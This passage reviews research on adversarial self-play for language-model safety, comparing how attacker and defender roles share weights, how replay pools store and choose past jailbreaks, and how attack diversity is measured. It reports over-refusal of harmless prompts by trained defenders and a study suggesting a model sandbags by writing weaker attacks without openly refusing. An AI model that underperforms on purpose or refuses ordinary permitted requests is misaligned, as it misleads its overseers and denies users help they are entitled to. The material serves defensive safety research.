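La Malfa and colleagues also examine the Nash equilibrium behind Self-RedTeam's safety guarantee. In the idealised game, refusing any prompt scores 0. Suppose the attacker sends only prompts for which no response can score above 0, and the defender refuses everything. The defender cannot gain by answering, and the attacker cannot push the defender's score below 0 by changing its prompts, so these strategies form an equilibrium.

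An ideal defender, which refuses harmful requests and helps with all others, would also score 0 against this attacker, so the game would give it the same score as a useless defender.

The same reasoning applies to two separate models, so sharing weights doesn't cause this problem. The reasoning also fits the idealised game better than Self-RedTeam's actual training, which includes harmless prompts and so penalises constant refusal.

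Safety Self-Play is at greater risk of over-refusal because it trains only on harmful goals and gives the defender the full reward for every refusal. Its defenders refused about a quarter of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench, which tests for this problem. That was a lower rate than four rival defences had, but Wang and colleagues give no figure for the undefended models or the two-model version. Some of the shared model's advantage over the two-model version could therefore come from refusing more often.

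### Separate adapters on a frozen model

La Malfa and colleagues propose a compromise, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play. It freezes the original model and gives each role its own low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights. Where the original model has a weight matrix *W*, the adapted model uses

*W* + *BA*

where *B* and *A* are two thin matrices with far fewer entries than *W*. Training changes only *B* and *A*, and each role has its own pair. The defender's updates therefore cannot alter the attacker's weights, although they still make its task harder. The adapters added only 0.9% to 3.3% to the number of parameters, which removes most of the memory advantage of sharing.

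To compare this design with Self-RedTeam, La Malfa and colleagues adapted its code and kept its prompts, training seeds and judge. They measured attack success on four sets of disguised harmful prompts:

| Qwen2.5 model | Training | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | DAN | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | None beyond the original | 28.2% | 94.9% | 67.7% | 24.1% |
| | Shared weights | 23.4% | 88.5% | 60.3% | 15.6% |
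| | Separate adapters | 12.2% | 72.1% | 32.0% | 8.8% |
| 7 billion | None beyond the original | 27.9% | 89.7% | 61.3% | 23.4% |
| | Shared weights | 17.8% | 72.6% | 42.3% | 15.6% |
| | Separate adapters | 16.9% | 75.6% | 38.3% | 15.6% |
| 14 billion | None beyond the original | 14.6% | 84.5% | 64.7% | 11.9% |
| | Shared weights | 11.6% | 66.1% | 46.7% | 5.6% |
| | Separate adapters | 13.1% | 70.6% | 44.6% | 9.3% |

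Separate adapters did much better than shared weights in the smallest model and about the same at 7 billion parameters. At 14 billion, shared weights did better on three of the four sets. The smallest model also kept more of its general ability with adapters. Its average score on five reasoning and mathematics tests fell from 74.5% to 73.8% with adapters and to 67.1% with shared weights. A small model may have too little capacity to learn both roles well. But the adapters also left the original weights unchanged, which could have protected the model even if one adapter had played both roles.

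The adapters were compared with a shared baseline, Self-RedTeam, that was much less effective than in its original results. On WildJailbreak, Self-RedTeam reduced attack success against the largest model from 84.5% to 66.1%, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported a fall from 74.2% to 27.2%. Different test conditions may explain part of the gap.

The adapters were also less reliable than they appear in the table. La Malfa and colleagues trained several versions for each model size and set them against one Self-RedTeam model. One 7-billion-parameter version began producing nonsense and complied with only 3.2% of harmless requests in XSTest, a test of over-refusal. They say the successful 7-billion-parameter version refused fewer harmless requests than the original model, based on a compliance rate of 91.5%. But their main results give 88.4%, below the original's 91.2%.

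### Which attackers were stronger?

La Malfa and colleagues next gave each trained attacker 100 harmful goals and had GPT-5.4 judge the results. The attackers faced the untrained Qwen model and then the defender from the rival system:

| Attacker | Untrained model, 3 billion | Untrained model, 7 billion | Rival defender, 3 billion | Rival defender, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | 18% | 9% | 6% | 6% |
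| Separate adapter | 35% | 24% | 17% | 18% |

The results against the untrained model are the best evidence that sharing weakens the attacker, because both attackers had the same target. In the smallest model, though, part of the gap arose because the shared attacker often wrote advice on improving a prompt instead of writing an attack.

La Malfa and colleagues conclude from the other two columns that the shared defender is "markedly more permissive". That does not follow, because each defender faced a different attacker, and the one facing the shared defender was already stronger. Comparing the defenders would require testing both against the same attackers.

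### What the angle between the gradients shows

In October 2026, La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, including Liu and Jaques from the Self-RedTeam work, measured the conflict directly in *Reflections and Fragments*. They trained separate adapters for attacks that split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions over several turns.

For each game they calculated the two directions *g*ᴀ and *g*ᴅ and the cosine of the angle between them:

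cosine = (*g*ᴀ · *g*ᴅ) / (|*g*ᴀ| |*g*ᴅ|)

A cosine of 1 means the weight updates for the two roles point in the same direction, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. At 0 they are perpendicular, so a small update for one role neither helps nor harms the other. If the cosine is negative, a small update that improves one role makes the other slightly worse.

On 250 harmful goals, with a Qwen model of 35 billion parameters, the results were:

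| How the gradients were calculated | Average cosine | Games with a negative cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Original model in both roles, shared weights | −0.00998 | 66% |
| Trained adapters in the two roles, gradients in the shared weights | −0.00505 | 60% |
| Trained adapters in the two roles, gradients in each adapter | −0.00012 | 53% |

Unrelated gradients would give a negative cosine in about half the games. The conflict in the shared weights was too consistent to be chance, while the figure for the separate adapters was indistinguishable from zero. In a further test, the researchers traced the conflict to the opposing rewards. When they removed the rewards and made each role's own text more likely, the cosine rose to +0.059, which gives some support to the idea that attacking and defending draw on related skills.

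The conflict was nevertheless very small. A cosine of −0.00998 corresponds to an angle of 90.6 degrees, just over a right angle, and the conflict cancelled only 0.9% of the combined update's squared length. The cosine depends on how training assigns credit. With a reward only for the final outcome, it was −0.057, about six times larger in magnitude but still close to zero.

Averaging over many games could shrink the conflict further. The average cosine between the attacker's gradient from one game and the defender's from another was +0.00095. A batch of *n* games contains *n* attacker–defender pairs from the same game and *n*(*n* − 1) from different games. If all the gradients were about the same length and the positive average were not just noise, the pairs from different games would outweigh the conflict within games in batches of 12 or more.

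These measurements make it unlikely that the two roles cancel each other out, at least at the start of training. They don't rule out a conflict that builds up slowly over hundreds of updates, because the shared-weights test used the original model rather than one already trained in both roles. The conflict could also be larger in a model with 3 billion parameters, where separate adapters helped most.

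### Good at diagnosing attacks, poor at proposing them

The claim that a model is well placed to attack itself assumes that it can both work out why an attack failed and write a better one. In *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026) tested these abilities separately on AI agents that use software tools. After each failed attack, a critic explained the failure and a proposer wrote the next attempt. The target could do either job in the session where it had just resisted the attack, or a separate session of the same model could do it. An attack counted as successful only if it caused the specified harmful change in a simulated environment.

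| Critic | Proposer | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Separate session | Separate session | 57.3% |
| Target's session | Separate session | 63.2% |
| Target's session | Target's session | 46.2% |

The target was the better critic partly because its session contained the reasoning that had led it to resist. Removing that reasoning lowered attack success by 6 to 17 percentage points. But the target was a poor proposer, in part because it often refused to help. Refusals occurred in 47.8% of tasks when it wrote the attacks, compared with 13.9% when a separate session wrote them.

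Refusals explained only part of the drop in attack success. When GPT-5.1 ran in OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, it refused only 3.6% of tasks, yet success on direct harmful requests still fell from 85.5% to 60.6%. Kang and colleagues consider this consistent with sandbagging, where the model writes weaker attacks without openly refusing, but they do not treat it as proof of a motive.

No training took place in this study, and all the sessions in a given comparison used the same model, so the results concern what a model has in its context, not whether two roles should share weights. The separate critic had the same weights as the target but gave less useful diagnoses, so sharing weights is not enough for an attacker to identify why the defender refused. The study is not evidence against sharing either, because the best arrangement used one model for both jobs, in separate sessions.

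In systems such as Self-RedTeam, letting the defender diagnose failed attacks for the attacker might improve training, whether or not the two share weights.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

The four studies tested different kinds of separation:

| Study | Models | Shared version | Separate version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters | One model | Two independent models | Shared defender better |
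| La Malfa and colleagues, May | Qwen2.5 with 3, 7 and 14 billion | One fully trained model | Two adapters on a frozen model | Separate defender better at 3 billion, mixed above |
| La Malfa and colleagues, October | Qwen3.6 with 35 billion | Both gradients in the same weights | One gradient in each adapter | Small conflict in the same weights only |
| Kang and colleagues | Untrained agents, including GPT-5.1 | One session | Two sessions of the same model | Target best as critic, separate session best as proposer |

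Wang and colleagues and La Malfa and colleagues both trained Qwen2.5-7B. At that size, using one shared model for both roles clearly beat using two independent models and roughly matched using two adapters. These results are compatible because adapters separate the roles and also limit how far training can change the model. Separation had its clearest advantage at 3 billion parameters, a size Wang and colleagues did not test.

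A fair experiment would start from one model and train four versions: one full model in both roles, two full models, one adapter in both roles, and two adapters. The May study lacked the shared-adapter control. If one shared adapter did as well as two adapters in the smallest model, the benefit would come from freezing the original weights and not from separating the roles. Two adapters have twice as many trainable weights as one, so the experiment would also need a shared adapter of double the size.

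All versions should use the same training seeds, judge, rewards and replay method, and receive equal tuning effort. Each role should also learn from the same number of games. A shared model learns from both roles' games, so if every model received the same total number of updates, the shared model would get less training as a defender than a separate defender model would.

Every attacker should then face every defender. The October study used this design to compare trained adapters with the original model on 1,040 harmful goals:

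| | Original defender | Trained defender |
|---|---|---|
| Original attacker | 18.6% | 8.2% |
| Trained attacker | 23.5% | 10.9% |

Each column compares the attackers, and each row compares the defenders. The same grid with shared and separate versions would show which design produced the stronger attacker and which the stronger defender. The comparison would also need refusal rates on harmless prompts, since the trained defender in the October study refused 7.4% of harmless requests, up from 2.1%. Each version would need several training runs, because a single collapse like the one at 7 billion parameters could determine the result.

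## How are past attacks stored, chosen and replayed?

Self-RedTeam and MAGIC learn from each batch of attacks and then discard it. Safety Self-Play and DACE keep some attacks in a pool and replay them later in training. The two methods have different rules for which attacks to keep, which to replay and when to remove them, and those rules determine which old weaknesses the defender keeps training against.

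### What goes into the pool

In Atari, a stored record included the player's old action, and the network learned from that action. The pools in safety training keep only the task, which is the attack prompt. When an old prompt is replayed, the current defender writes a new response, the judge scores it, and the update uses that response. The defender therefore learns on-policy even when the prompt comes from a much earlier attacker. However, the pool's estimate of how dangerous each prompt is can go out of date.

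Safety Self-Play has one pool for each role. When a role's reward falls below 0.5, Wang and colleagues store the task it failed. The attacker's pool receives the harmful goal without the failed prompt, so the attacker has to write a new attack when the goal returns. The defender's pool receives the attack prompt that beat it. The judge's score from 1 to 5 sets both rewards, and so decides what training stores:

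| Judge's score | Attacker's reward | Defender's reward | Stored for replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (refusal or safe redirection) | 0 | 1 | The goal |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | The goal |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Nothing |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.25 | The attack prompt |
| 5 (full compliance) | 1 | 0 | The attack prompt |

Replay begins once each pool holds more than one batch (eight items). Both pools grew quickly at first and levelled off at about 80 items each around step 75. Wang and colleagues found that newer prompts gradually displaced older ones in the defender's pool, and only a few from early in training remained at the end.

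### How Safety Self-Play chooses what to replay

The selection rule is an upper confidence bound, a method for choosing between options whose value is uncertain. It favours options that look valuable and adds a bonus for those it has rarely tried. In Safety Self-Play, a valuable item is one on which the model does badly. Item *i* has the priority

(1 − rᵢ) + c × √( ln N / (nᵢ + 1) )

where rᵢ is the latest reward on the item, nᵢ is the number of times training has replayed it, N is the number of items in the pool and c sets the size of the bonus. Wang and colleagues set c to √2. (Their pseudocode instead describes N as the total number of replays, which would make the bonus grow during training.)

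Take a pool of 80 items. A prompt that beats the defender completely has a reward of 0, and if training has already replayed it four times, its priority is

1 + √2 × √(ln 80 / 5) ≈ 2.32

A prompt with a reward of 0.25 that training has never replayed has the priority

0.75 + √2 × √(ln 80) ≈ 3.71

The less dangerous prompt goes first because the bonus for novelty far outweighs the difference in reward.

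This happens often, because every item in the pool has a reward of either 0 or 0.25. A higher reward would have kept it out. The first part of the formula can therefore differ by at most 0.25 between two items. In a pool of 80, the bonus is 2.96 for an item with no replays, 2.09 after one and 1.71 after two, and both drops are larger than 0.25. If training always takes the items with the highest priority, it replays every item once before replaying any twice, and every item twice before replaying any a third time. The severity of the failure starts to matter only after that.

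The rule works mostly as a queue, with new arrivals at the front. It keeps returning to rarely visited cases but gives little extra practice on the hardest ones, although Wang and colleagues describe it as a way to concentrate on both. Each new failure is replayed before persistent old ones.

### When an attack counts as solved

After each replay, the new reward replaces the old one. If the new reward is 0.5 or more, training removes the item from the pool so that later replays can use unsolved cases.

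This threshold conflicts with the way Wang and colleagues evaluate the finished model. In the evaluation, an attack succeeds if the response scores 3 or more, which they describe as a clear violation that substantially fulfils the attacker's intent. In training, a score of 3 gives the defender a reward of 0.5, which is enough to keep a prompt out of the pool or remove one already there. If a stored prompt first draws a response that scores 5 and later one that scores 3, the pool drops it as solved, although the evaluation would still count it as a successful attack. Setting the threshold for the defender's reward slightly above 0.5 would fix this.

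A prompt also leaves the pool after the defender resists it in a single replay, which may be luck. If a prompt beats the defender 70% of the time, each replay has a 30% chance of removing it. The chance that it is removed within three replays is about 66%, even if the defender has not improved.

### What replay added to Safety Self-Play

Wang and colleagues trained one version without replay and another that drew items from the pool at random. They tested each with the same six attack methods they had used to compare shared and separate models. The average attack success rates were:

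| Starting model | No replay | Random replay | Priority replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.1% | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 9.4% | 8.4% | 6.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.6% | 4.0% | 2.1% |
| Mistral 3 8B | 6.5% | 5.6% | 5.3% |

Both kinds of replay did better than no replay in all 24 pairings of model and attack, which is the best evidence that replay helped. But the gain was small compared with the effect of self-play. The same attacks succeeded 77.7% of the time on average against the undefended Qwen model. Self-play without replay reduced this to 5.1%, and adding replay reduced it by about three more percentage points.

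The case for the priority rule is weaker. Wang and colleagues state that every attack succeeded least often against the full system, but their results include four exceptions, in which random replay did better by only 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points. One was GCG on Vicuna. The other three were among the six tests on Mistral, and involved GCG, PAIR and TAP, a method that extends PAIR by exploring several lines of attack at once. Most of the gain on Mistral came from having any replay at all, while most of the gain on Qwen and Llama came from the priority rule.

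The large gains on Qwen and Llama are hard to explain if the priority rule acts mostly as a queue. The rule halved the average success rate compared with random replay, even though random draws from a small pool would also visit every item fairly often, only less evenly. Replaying new failures soon after they occur may help, but Wang and colleagues did not compare the rule with a simple queue, so it is unclear whether the formula adds anything.

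The full system's success rate on Vicuna for an attack called SAA is also inconsistent, at 5.1% in the main results and 10.1% in the comparison with the reduced versions. The 6.5% average in the table uses the higher figure, and the lower one would make it 5.7%. Priority replay does better than random replay with either figure.

The experiments were small, with models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, batches of eight and three training iterations. Wang and colleagues averaged three runs but give no spread for the individual results, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be noise. They don't say whether the version without replay received extra new attacks in place of the replayed ones. If it did not, part of replay's benefit may come from more training.

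### How DACE estimates the danger of an old attack

*DACE* criticises Safety Self-Play for relying on one score per attack. A single score cannot distinguish a lucky refusal from a real improvement, and it stays the same between replays even though the defender is changing. *DACE* also argues that the score treats an attack tried once like one tried ten times. This is only partly fair, because the novelty bonus in Safety Self-Play depends on the number of replays. But the bonus affects only the order of replay, and a single good response still removes an attack no matter how often it has succeeded before.

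DACE instead treats each stored attack like a biased coin with an unknown chance of beating the defender. It keeps two counts, *s* for replays on which the attack succeeded and *f* for replays on which it failed. The counts define a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible chance from 0 to 1 is. The curve starts flat and narrows as evidence accumulates. Its average is the estimated threat:

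estimated threat = (1 + s) / (2 + s + f)

An attack enters the pool after it has beaten the defender once, so it starts with *s* = 1, *f* = 0 and an estimate of 2/3. At the start of every training round, DACE multiplies both counts by 0.9. This decay gives recent evidence more weight and makes the estimate less certain if there is no new evidence.

Training removes an attack when its estimate is below 0.45 and its two counts add up to more than 2. The second condition prevents one refusal from removing a new attack. If the defender blocks the attack in each of the next two rounds, the figures are:

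| Event | *s* | *f* | Estimated threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack succeeds and enters the pool | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Next round: decay, then a blocked replay | 0.9 | 1 | 0.49 |
| Following round: decay, then another blocked replay | 0.81 | 1.9 | 0.38 |

A stored attack is removed after two blocked replays at the earliest. One appendix of *DACE* gives this figure, which matches the arithmetic, but another gives three or four.

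The defender is also less likely to block a replay than in Safety Self-Play, because it writes four responses to each prompt and the attack succeeds if any of them is unsafe. An attack that works on 20% of single responses will therefore succeed in about 59% of replays. The defender will block it twice in a row only about 17% of the time, so an occasional weakness has a good chance of staying in the pool. But the estimated threat is the chance of at least one failure in four responses, which can be much higher than the attack's success rate per response.

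DACE counts an attack as successful if it makes the defender answer a harmful request or refuse a harmless one, but the published rule for updating the pool mentions only unsafe responses. Taken literally, the rule would record every replay of a harmless prompt as a failed attack, even if the defender still refused, and training would soon remove the prompt from the pool. The judge uses different instructions for harmless requests, which may avoid this problem, but *DACE* does not explain how.

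### Why chance plays a part in the selection

DACE uses Thompson sampling to choose attacks for replay. It draws one random value from each attack's Beta distribution and replays the 32 attacks with the highest values. Dangerous attacks tend to get high values, but so do attacks with little evidence about them, because their distributions are wide.

A new attack and one with seven successes and three failures both have an estimated threat of 2/3. The new attack has a 19% chance of drawing a value above 0.9, compared with about 2% for the well-tested one. In a large pool, where only the attacks with the highest draws are selected, the new attack is much more likely to be replayed. As in Safety Self-Play, the rule favours attacks with little testing, but it does so through random draws and can also pick a familiar attack that remains dangerous.

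Most estimates in the pool are probably based on few trials. The pool can hold 4,000 attacks, and *DACE* lists 300 training steps for each model. At 32 replays a step, the defender would face at most 9,600 replays, an average of 2.4 for each place in a full pool. The initial estimate and the removal rule therefore matter more than they would if each attack were replayed dozens of times.

Each defender batch combines the 32 old attacks with 64 new ones. DACE trains the defender with GRPO and calculates advantages separately for each prompt. If it compared responses across the whole batch, a fairly good response to a hard old attack could get a lower advantage than a mediocre response to an easy new one. Even with separate comparisons, the defender learns almost nothing when all four responses to an attack are equally bad, so the attacks that most reliably beat the defender can be the least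 useful to replay.

### What DACE's pool contributes

An appendix of *DACE* tests the pool separately from the system's two changes to the attacker. The first change gives the attacker a grid of 120 strategies to choose from, and the second rewards it for using neglected parts of the grid. All versions started from Qwen2.5-7B and faced disguised harmful prompts from WildJailbreak:

| Version | Attack success rate |
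|---|---|
| MAGIC, without a pool | 19.8% |
| MAGIC with the pool | 17.8% |
| MAGIC with the pool and strategy grid | 15.0% |
| Full DACE | 6.8% |
| Full DACE without the pool | 16.0% |

The pool's apparent value depends on the rest of the system. Adding it to MAGIC lowered attack success by 2 percentage points, while removing it from full DACE raised attack success by 9.2 points. *DACE* attributes the smaller effect in MAGIC to the narrower range of attacks its attacker supplies, since old attacks are more useful for practice if they cover many kinds of threat.

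The 2-point gain is too small to show that the pool helps by itself. Three training runs of MAGIC ended at 18.1%, 19.8% and 21.2%, and the single run with the pool ended barely below the best of them. The 9.2-point difference between full DACE and the version without the pool is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The version without the pool was run only once, but the difference is much larger than the variation between three runs of full DACE, which ended between 6.2% and 7.6%.

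The choice of judge is a more serious problem. Qwen3Guard both supplied the training rewards and scored these tests. When GPT-4o scored full DACE and MAGIC on the same set of prompts, their attack success rates were almost the same, at 25.7% and 26.2%. With a third judge, WildGuard, the gap was still wide, at 25.7% and 46.7%. *DACE* does not report scores from the other judges for the version without the pool, so the pool's contribution may be smaller than 9.2 points.

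Removing the pool from the full system lowered the share of harmless XSTest prompts it answered from 94% to 90%, and its win rate on everyday instructions from 36.0% to 30.5%. The pool therefore did not make the defender safer simply by making it refuse more. Replaying old attacks increased the number of responses the models had to generate in each round by about 25%. *DACE* says the ablations had matched budgets but doesn't specify whether new attacks replaced the missing replays.

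In *DACE*, the average estimated threat in the pool stayed between about 0.6 and 0.7 throughout training, which is what one would expect even if replay provided no information. *DACE* treats this as further evidence that the pool tracks real threats, arguing that without fresh evidence, decay would have pulled the average towards 0.5. But decay is slow enough that an attack that was never replayed would still have an estimate of 0.58 after nine rounds, and a pool of untested attacks spread evenly over ten rounds would average about 0.62.

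### How the two systems handle stale scores

Lin's warning about outdated experiences applies to the scores in both pools. The simplest remedy is to test each attack again. Safety Self-Play replaces the old score completely at every replay, so the score changes at once if the defender has improved. However, one unusual response can erase everything the earlier replays had shown.

DACE reacts more slowly because it adds each result to the existing evidence, but its estimates are steadier. Its decay also continues between replays, so the estimate for an attack that has not been replayed for several rounds gradually becomes less certain and its random draws vary more. Safety Self-Play leaves an item's reward unchanged between replays and relies on the novelty bonus to bring the item back.

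Decay can mean different things in different systems. *DACE* compares its own pool with PIA, whose attacker adopts invented personas. PIA keeps a family tree of these personas and passes credit for a successful attack back to the persona's ancestors, with the credit decaying for more distant ones. This helps the attacker find promising families of personas, but it does not reduce the weight of results from before the defender changed.

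Neither Safety Self-Play nor DACE has a rule for retesting attacks it has removed. If the defender later loses its resistance to one, the change will go undetected unless the attacker happens to write the same prompt again. *DACE* argues that removal affects only one example, since its attacker keeps producing new attacks of the same kind. That holds only while the attacker can still write effective attacks of that kind. Keeping a sample of removed attacks and retesting them occasionally would be a more direct check.

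In DACE, even the imperfect pool appears to help, since removing it more than tripled the success of early attacks against the final defender.

### Fine-tuning on confirmed successes

A pool needs no priorities or decay if each round of training collects and uses a new set of successful attacks. *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) took this approach with Llama 3.1 8B as the defender. The attacker learned to rewrite harmful requests by trial and error, without examples of jailbreaks. The researchers collected about 800 rewrites that had beaten the defender and trained the defender on them in two stages.

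The first stage trained the defender with GRPO on the stored attacks and about 800 plainly worded harmful requests. Complying earned a reward of 0, and refusing earned at least 0.55, with more for a well-reasoned refusal. The original model complied with all the stored attacks, which gave GRPO little training signal. Even so, the defender refused 48% of the stored attacks after this stage.

For the second stage, Markasserithodi and colleagues sampled several responses to each stored attack, with extra randomness to make unusual answers more likely. They kept the best refusal. If none of the responses was a refusal, another model wrote one. They then trained the defender to imitate these refusals through supervised fine-tuning. Imitation does not require a mixture of good and bad responses, so it can teach the model to stop attacks that had always succeeded. The training data also included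 refusals of plainly worded harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones.

They tested the defender with five attack methods not used in training. The average StrongREJECT score, which is 0 for a refusal and rises to 1 for a convincing and specific harmful answer, fell from 0.479 to 0.272, a reduction of 43.2%. Results varied widely between attacks. On one of the two sets of requests, the score for AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts, fell by 75%, while the score for attacks translated into less common languages rose from 0.040 to 0.115.

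To test whether the source of the stored attacks mattered, Markasserithodi and colleagues repeated the same two stages with successful PAIR attacks. The average reduction was only 28.6%. The PAIR-trained defender did well against PAIR but worse against attacks that work differently. This fits *DACE*'s account of why its pool needed a varied attacker, and suggests that which attacks are stored can matter more than how training reuses them. However, the comparison involved only one base model, and the two sets of attacks may have differed in more than variety.

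Training made the defender safer but much less useful. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and reasoning marked out of 10, fell from 7.42 to 5.50. It refused none of 100 ordinary harmless requests, but those came from Alpaca, the same collection that had supplied the harmless training examples. It complied with only 44.4% of the safe prompts in XSTest, many of which resemble harmful ones. For harmless questions set in games or fiction, the figure was 8%. The stored attacks often used fictional settings, and the defender seems to have learned to refuse requests involving fiction in general.

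After three cycles of attack and defence, the average reduction in the StrongREJECT score reached 76%. Each cycle trained the defender on that cycle's attacks, as in MART, so there were no old danger scores to become outdated. But this schedule doesn't guarantee that the defender will be trained again on a weakness it fixed two cycles earlier.

### Searching a memory when a prompt arrives

Stored attacks can also help after training. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution*, describe a system called EvoSafety that leaves the defender's weights unchanged. It handles each prompt in four steps:

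1. A search model finds the two most similar attacks in a memory bank.
2. A helper model with 3 billion parameters reads the new prompt and the two old attacks.
3. The helper writes a short safety message suited to the prompt.
4. The defender receives this message in front of the user's prompt and writes its response.

In another mode, the system uses the message to predict whether the defender would refuse the prompt, and if so, blocks it. The bank starts with attacks from WildJailbreak and grows during training as the attacker writes more. Zhang and colleagues trained the helper with reinforcement learning on attacks and on school mathematics problems. Including the mathematics problems made the helper less likely to write the same instruction to refuse for every prompt.

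This is retrieval rather than experience replay in the strict sense, because using a stored attack at this point does not change any weights. The bank stores only the text of each attack, and attacks are chosen by their similarity to the new prompt, so there are no danger estimates to go stale when the defender changes.

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of the memory on prompts that had already beaten the undefended models:

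| Size of the defender | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 20.6% | 13.3% |
| 8 billion parameters | 7.9% | 2.4% |
| 70 billion parameters | 9.9% | 3.8% |

Retrieval roughly halved the attacks' average success rate, but the helper stopped most of the attacks even without it. The test may also exaggerate the value of the memory, because Zhang and colleagues describe restricting the helper to the current prompt, not training a new one to work without examples. A helper trained that way from the start might have done better.

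A memory bank can be updated without retraining. When Zhang and colleagues added newer attacks, attack success rates fell in seven of nine tests and rose by less than 0.3 percentage points in the other two. Against an attacker whose methods were not used in training, the rate fell from 14.8% to 4.3% on the smallest defender, but only from 21.7% to 19.9% on the largest. The researchers describe the added attacks as the "current adversarial prompts", so some of the improvement may come from recognising attacks very similar to those in the test.

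The same helper and memory can protect several defenders, so each one doesn't have to be trained separately. But every request needs a memory search and a response from the helper model, and the protection disappears if someone runs the defender without the helper and memory. Training on old attacks takes more work at the outset, but its effects stay in the defender's weights.

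## Does replay make the attacks more diverse?

The pools in Safety Self-Play and DACE supply old attacks mainly to the defender, but an attacker can also learn from its own stored attempts. This should slow attack collapse, because a rare success stays in training even after the attacker has stopped writing anything like it. In the experiments so far, however, most of the extra variety came from a defender that keeps learning, a reward for neglected strategies, or a more stable training method, rather than from replay. Storing attacks more clearly benefits the defender, which can train on a wider range of them than the attacker is producing at any one time.

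### How to measure diversity

Self-BLEU measures how much wording is repeated across a set of attacks. It is based on BLEU, a score from machine translation that counts the short word sequences a text shares with other texts. Self-BLEU scores each attack against the rest of the set and averages the results. Identical attacks score 1 and attacks with no wording in common score 0, so a lower score means more variety.

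Embedding measures compare the meanings of attacks. Liu and colleagues used this approach, turning each attack into a list of numbers. The similarity of two attacks is the cosine of the angle between their lists, and cosine distance is 1 minus that similarity. Researchers usually report the average over all pairs.

An attacker can score well on both measures while repeating a single trick, by swapping synonyms, reordering the sentence or changing the details of the request. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) gives six example prompts from an attacker with a fairly high cosine distance, and all six ask how to find out where someone lives or is staying.

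Yun and colleagues therefore propose categorical distance. The judge assigns each attack to one of 11 harm categories, and the distance between two attacks is 0 if they share a category and 1 otherwise. The average distance is the chance that two randomly chosen attacks belong to different categories. It is 0 if all the attacks fall into one category and about 0.91 if they are spread evenly across all 11.

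Categories describe the subject of an attack but not the method, so an attacker that used the same role-play for every subject would still score well. *DACE* uses a grid that combines 12 categories of harm with 10 styles, such as slang, misspelling, role-play, hypothetical questions and pretending to be an authority. Coverage is the share of the 120 cells that contain at least one attack. It doesn't measure how many attacks each cell contains, so *DACE* also reports entropy.

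The choice of diversity measure matters more when the measure is part of the reward. *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains an attacker, a defender and a judge together. According to *DACE*, the attacker is penalised for high self-BLEU and for sentences that are too similar. Tan and colleagues report that the attacker became 20% to 50% more effective while its attacks stayed highly diverse. *DACE* argues that an attacker can avoid such a penalty by rewording the same strategy. The system has no replay pool, so if its attacks really are diverse, it did not need replay to make them so.

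### How an attacker can learn from old attempts

Most reinforcement learning for language models is on-policy. Each update estimates how the attacker's average reward would change, averaged over attacks the current attacker would write. A pool of old attempts contains too many attacks that earlier versions favoured. The algorithm can correct for this by weighting each old attack by its current probability divided by its old one, but these weights become extreme for long texts. If the current attacker gives each of an attack's 50 tokens a probability 10% higher than the earlier version did, the weight is 1.1⁵⁰, about 117.

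Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) avoid these weights in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming* by using a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, a training method that aims to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward. An ordinary attacker does best by repeating the attack with the highest reward, but a GFlowNet attacker should also write attacks with lower rewards, though less often.

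Lee and colleagues define the reward of an attack *x* as

R(x) = s(x)^(1/β) × π₀(x)^(1/γ)

Here *s* is the judge's estimate of the probability that a response is harmful, geometrically averaged over five responses, and π₀ is the probability that the original attacker would write the prompt. The second factor discourages gibberish. The constants β and γ control how strongly the reward favours harmful responses and natural wording.

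The attacker then learns by minimising the trajectory balance loss:

L(x) = [ log Z + log π(x) − log R(x) ]²

π(x) is the probability that the current attacker writes the prompt. Z is a number learned during training, which should end up equal to the sum of the rewards of all possible prompts. The loss is zero when π(x) = R(x) / Z, so each prompt then has exactly its share of the total reward.

Suppose there are only three possible prompts, with rewards of 6, 3 and 1. Z is 10, and the correct probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the attacker writes the second prompt only 10% of the time, the loss on that prompt is (log 1/3)², or about 1.21, and the update makes it more likely. The calculation uses the prompt, its reward and its current probability, so the prompt can come from the current attacker, an earlier version of it, or a person.

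The loss is therefore valid for samples from any source. If it is zero for every possible prompt, the attacker has the right distribution, whichever prompts were used in training. The source still affects which errors training corrects first, and training cannot correct errors on prompts it never sees. Replay therefore helps when an attacker finds an unusual successful prompt once and then gives it such a low probability that it never writes it again. If that prompt is in the pool, training can keep raising its probability to the correct level.

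Lee and colleagues attacked fixed models, so their stored rewards stayed valid. If the defender were also learning, Lin's warning about outdated experiences would apply to the attacker's pool too.

Even a perfectly trained GFlowNet attacker can be repetitive. Lee and colleagues set β to 0.1, which raises the judge's score to the tenth power, so a prompt scoring 0.9 is about 357 times as likely as an equally natural one scoring 0.5. The reward also applies to individual texts, not to strategies. If one trick has a thousand equally good wordings and another has ten, the ideal attacker uses the first trick a hundred times as often. This may be why the GFlowNet attacker in Yun and colleagues' examples kept asking about people's whereabouts.

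### What stored attempts added to GFlowNet red teaming

Lee and colleagues reused the attacker's past attempts in two stages. During the main training, each item in a batch was equally likely to be a new attack or one from the replay pool. The stored attacks already had rewards, so the defender didn't have to respond to them again. The researchers then returned the attacker to its starting weights and trained it to imitate all the successful, natural-sounding prompts it had found. This second stage gave every stored success equal weight, which removed the strong preference for the highest-scoring ones.

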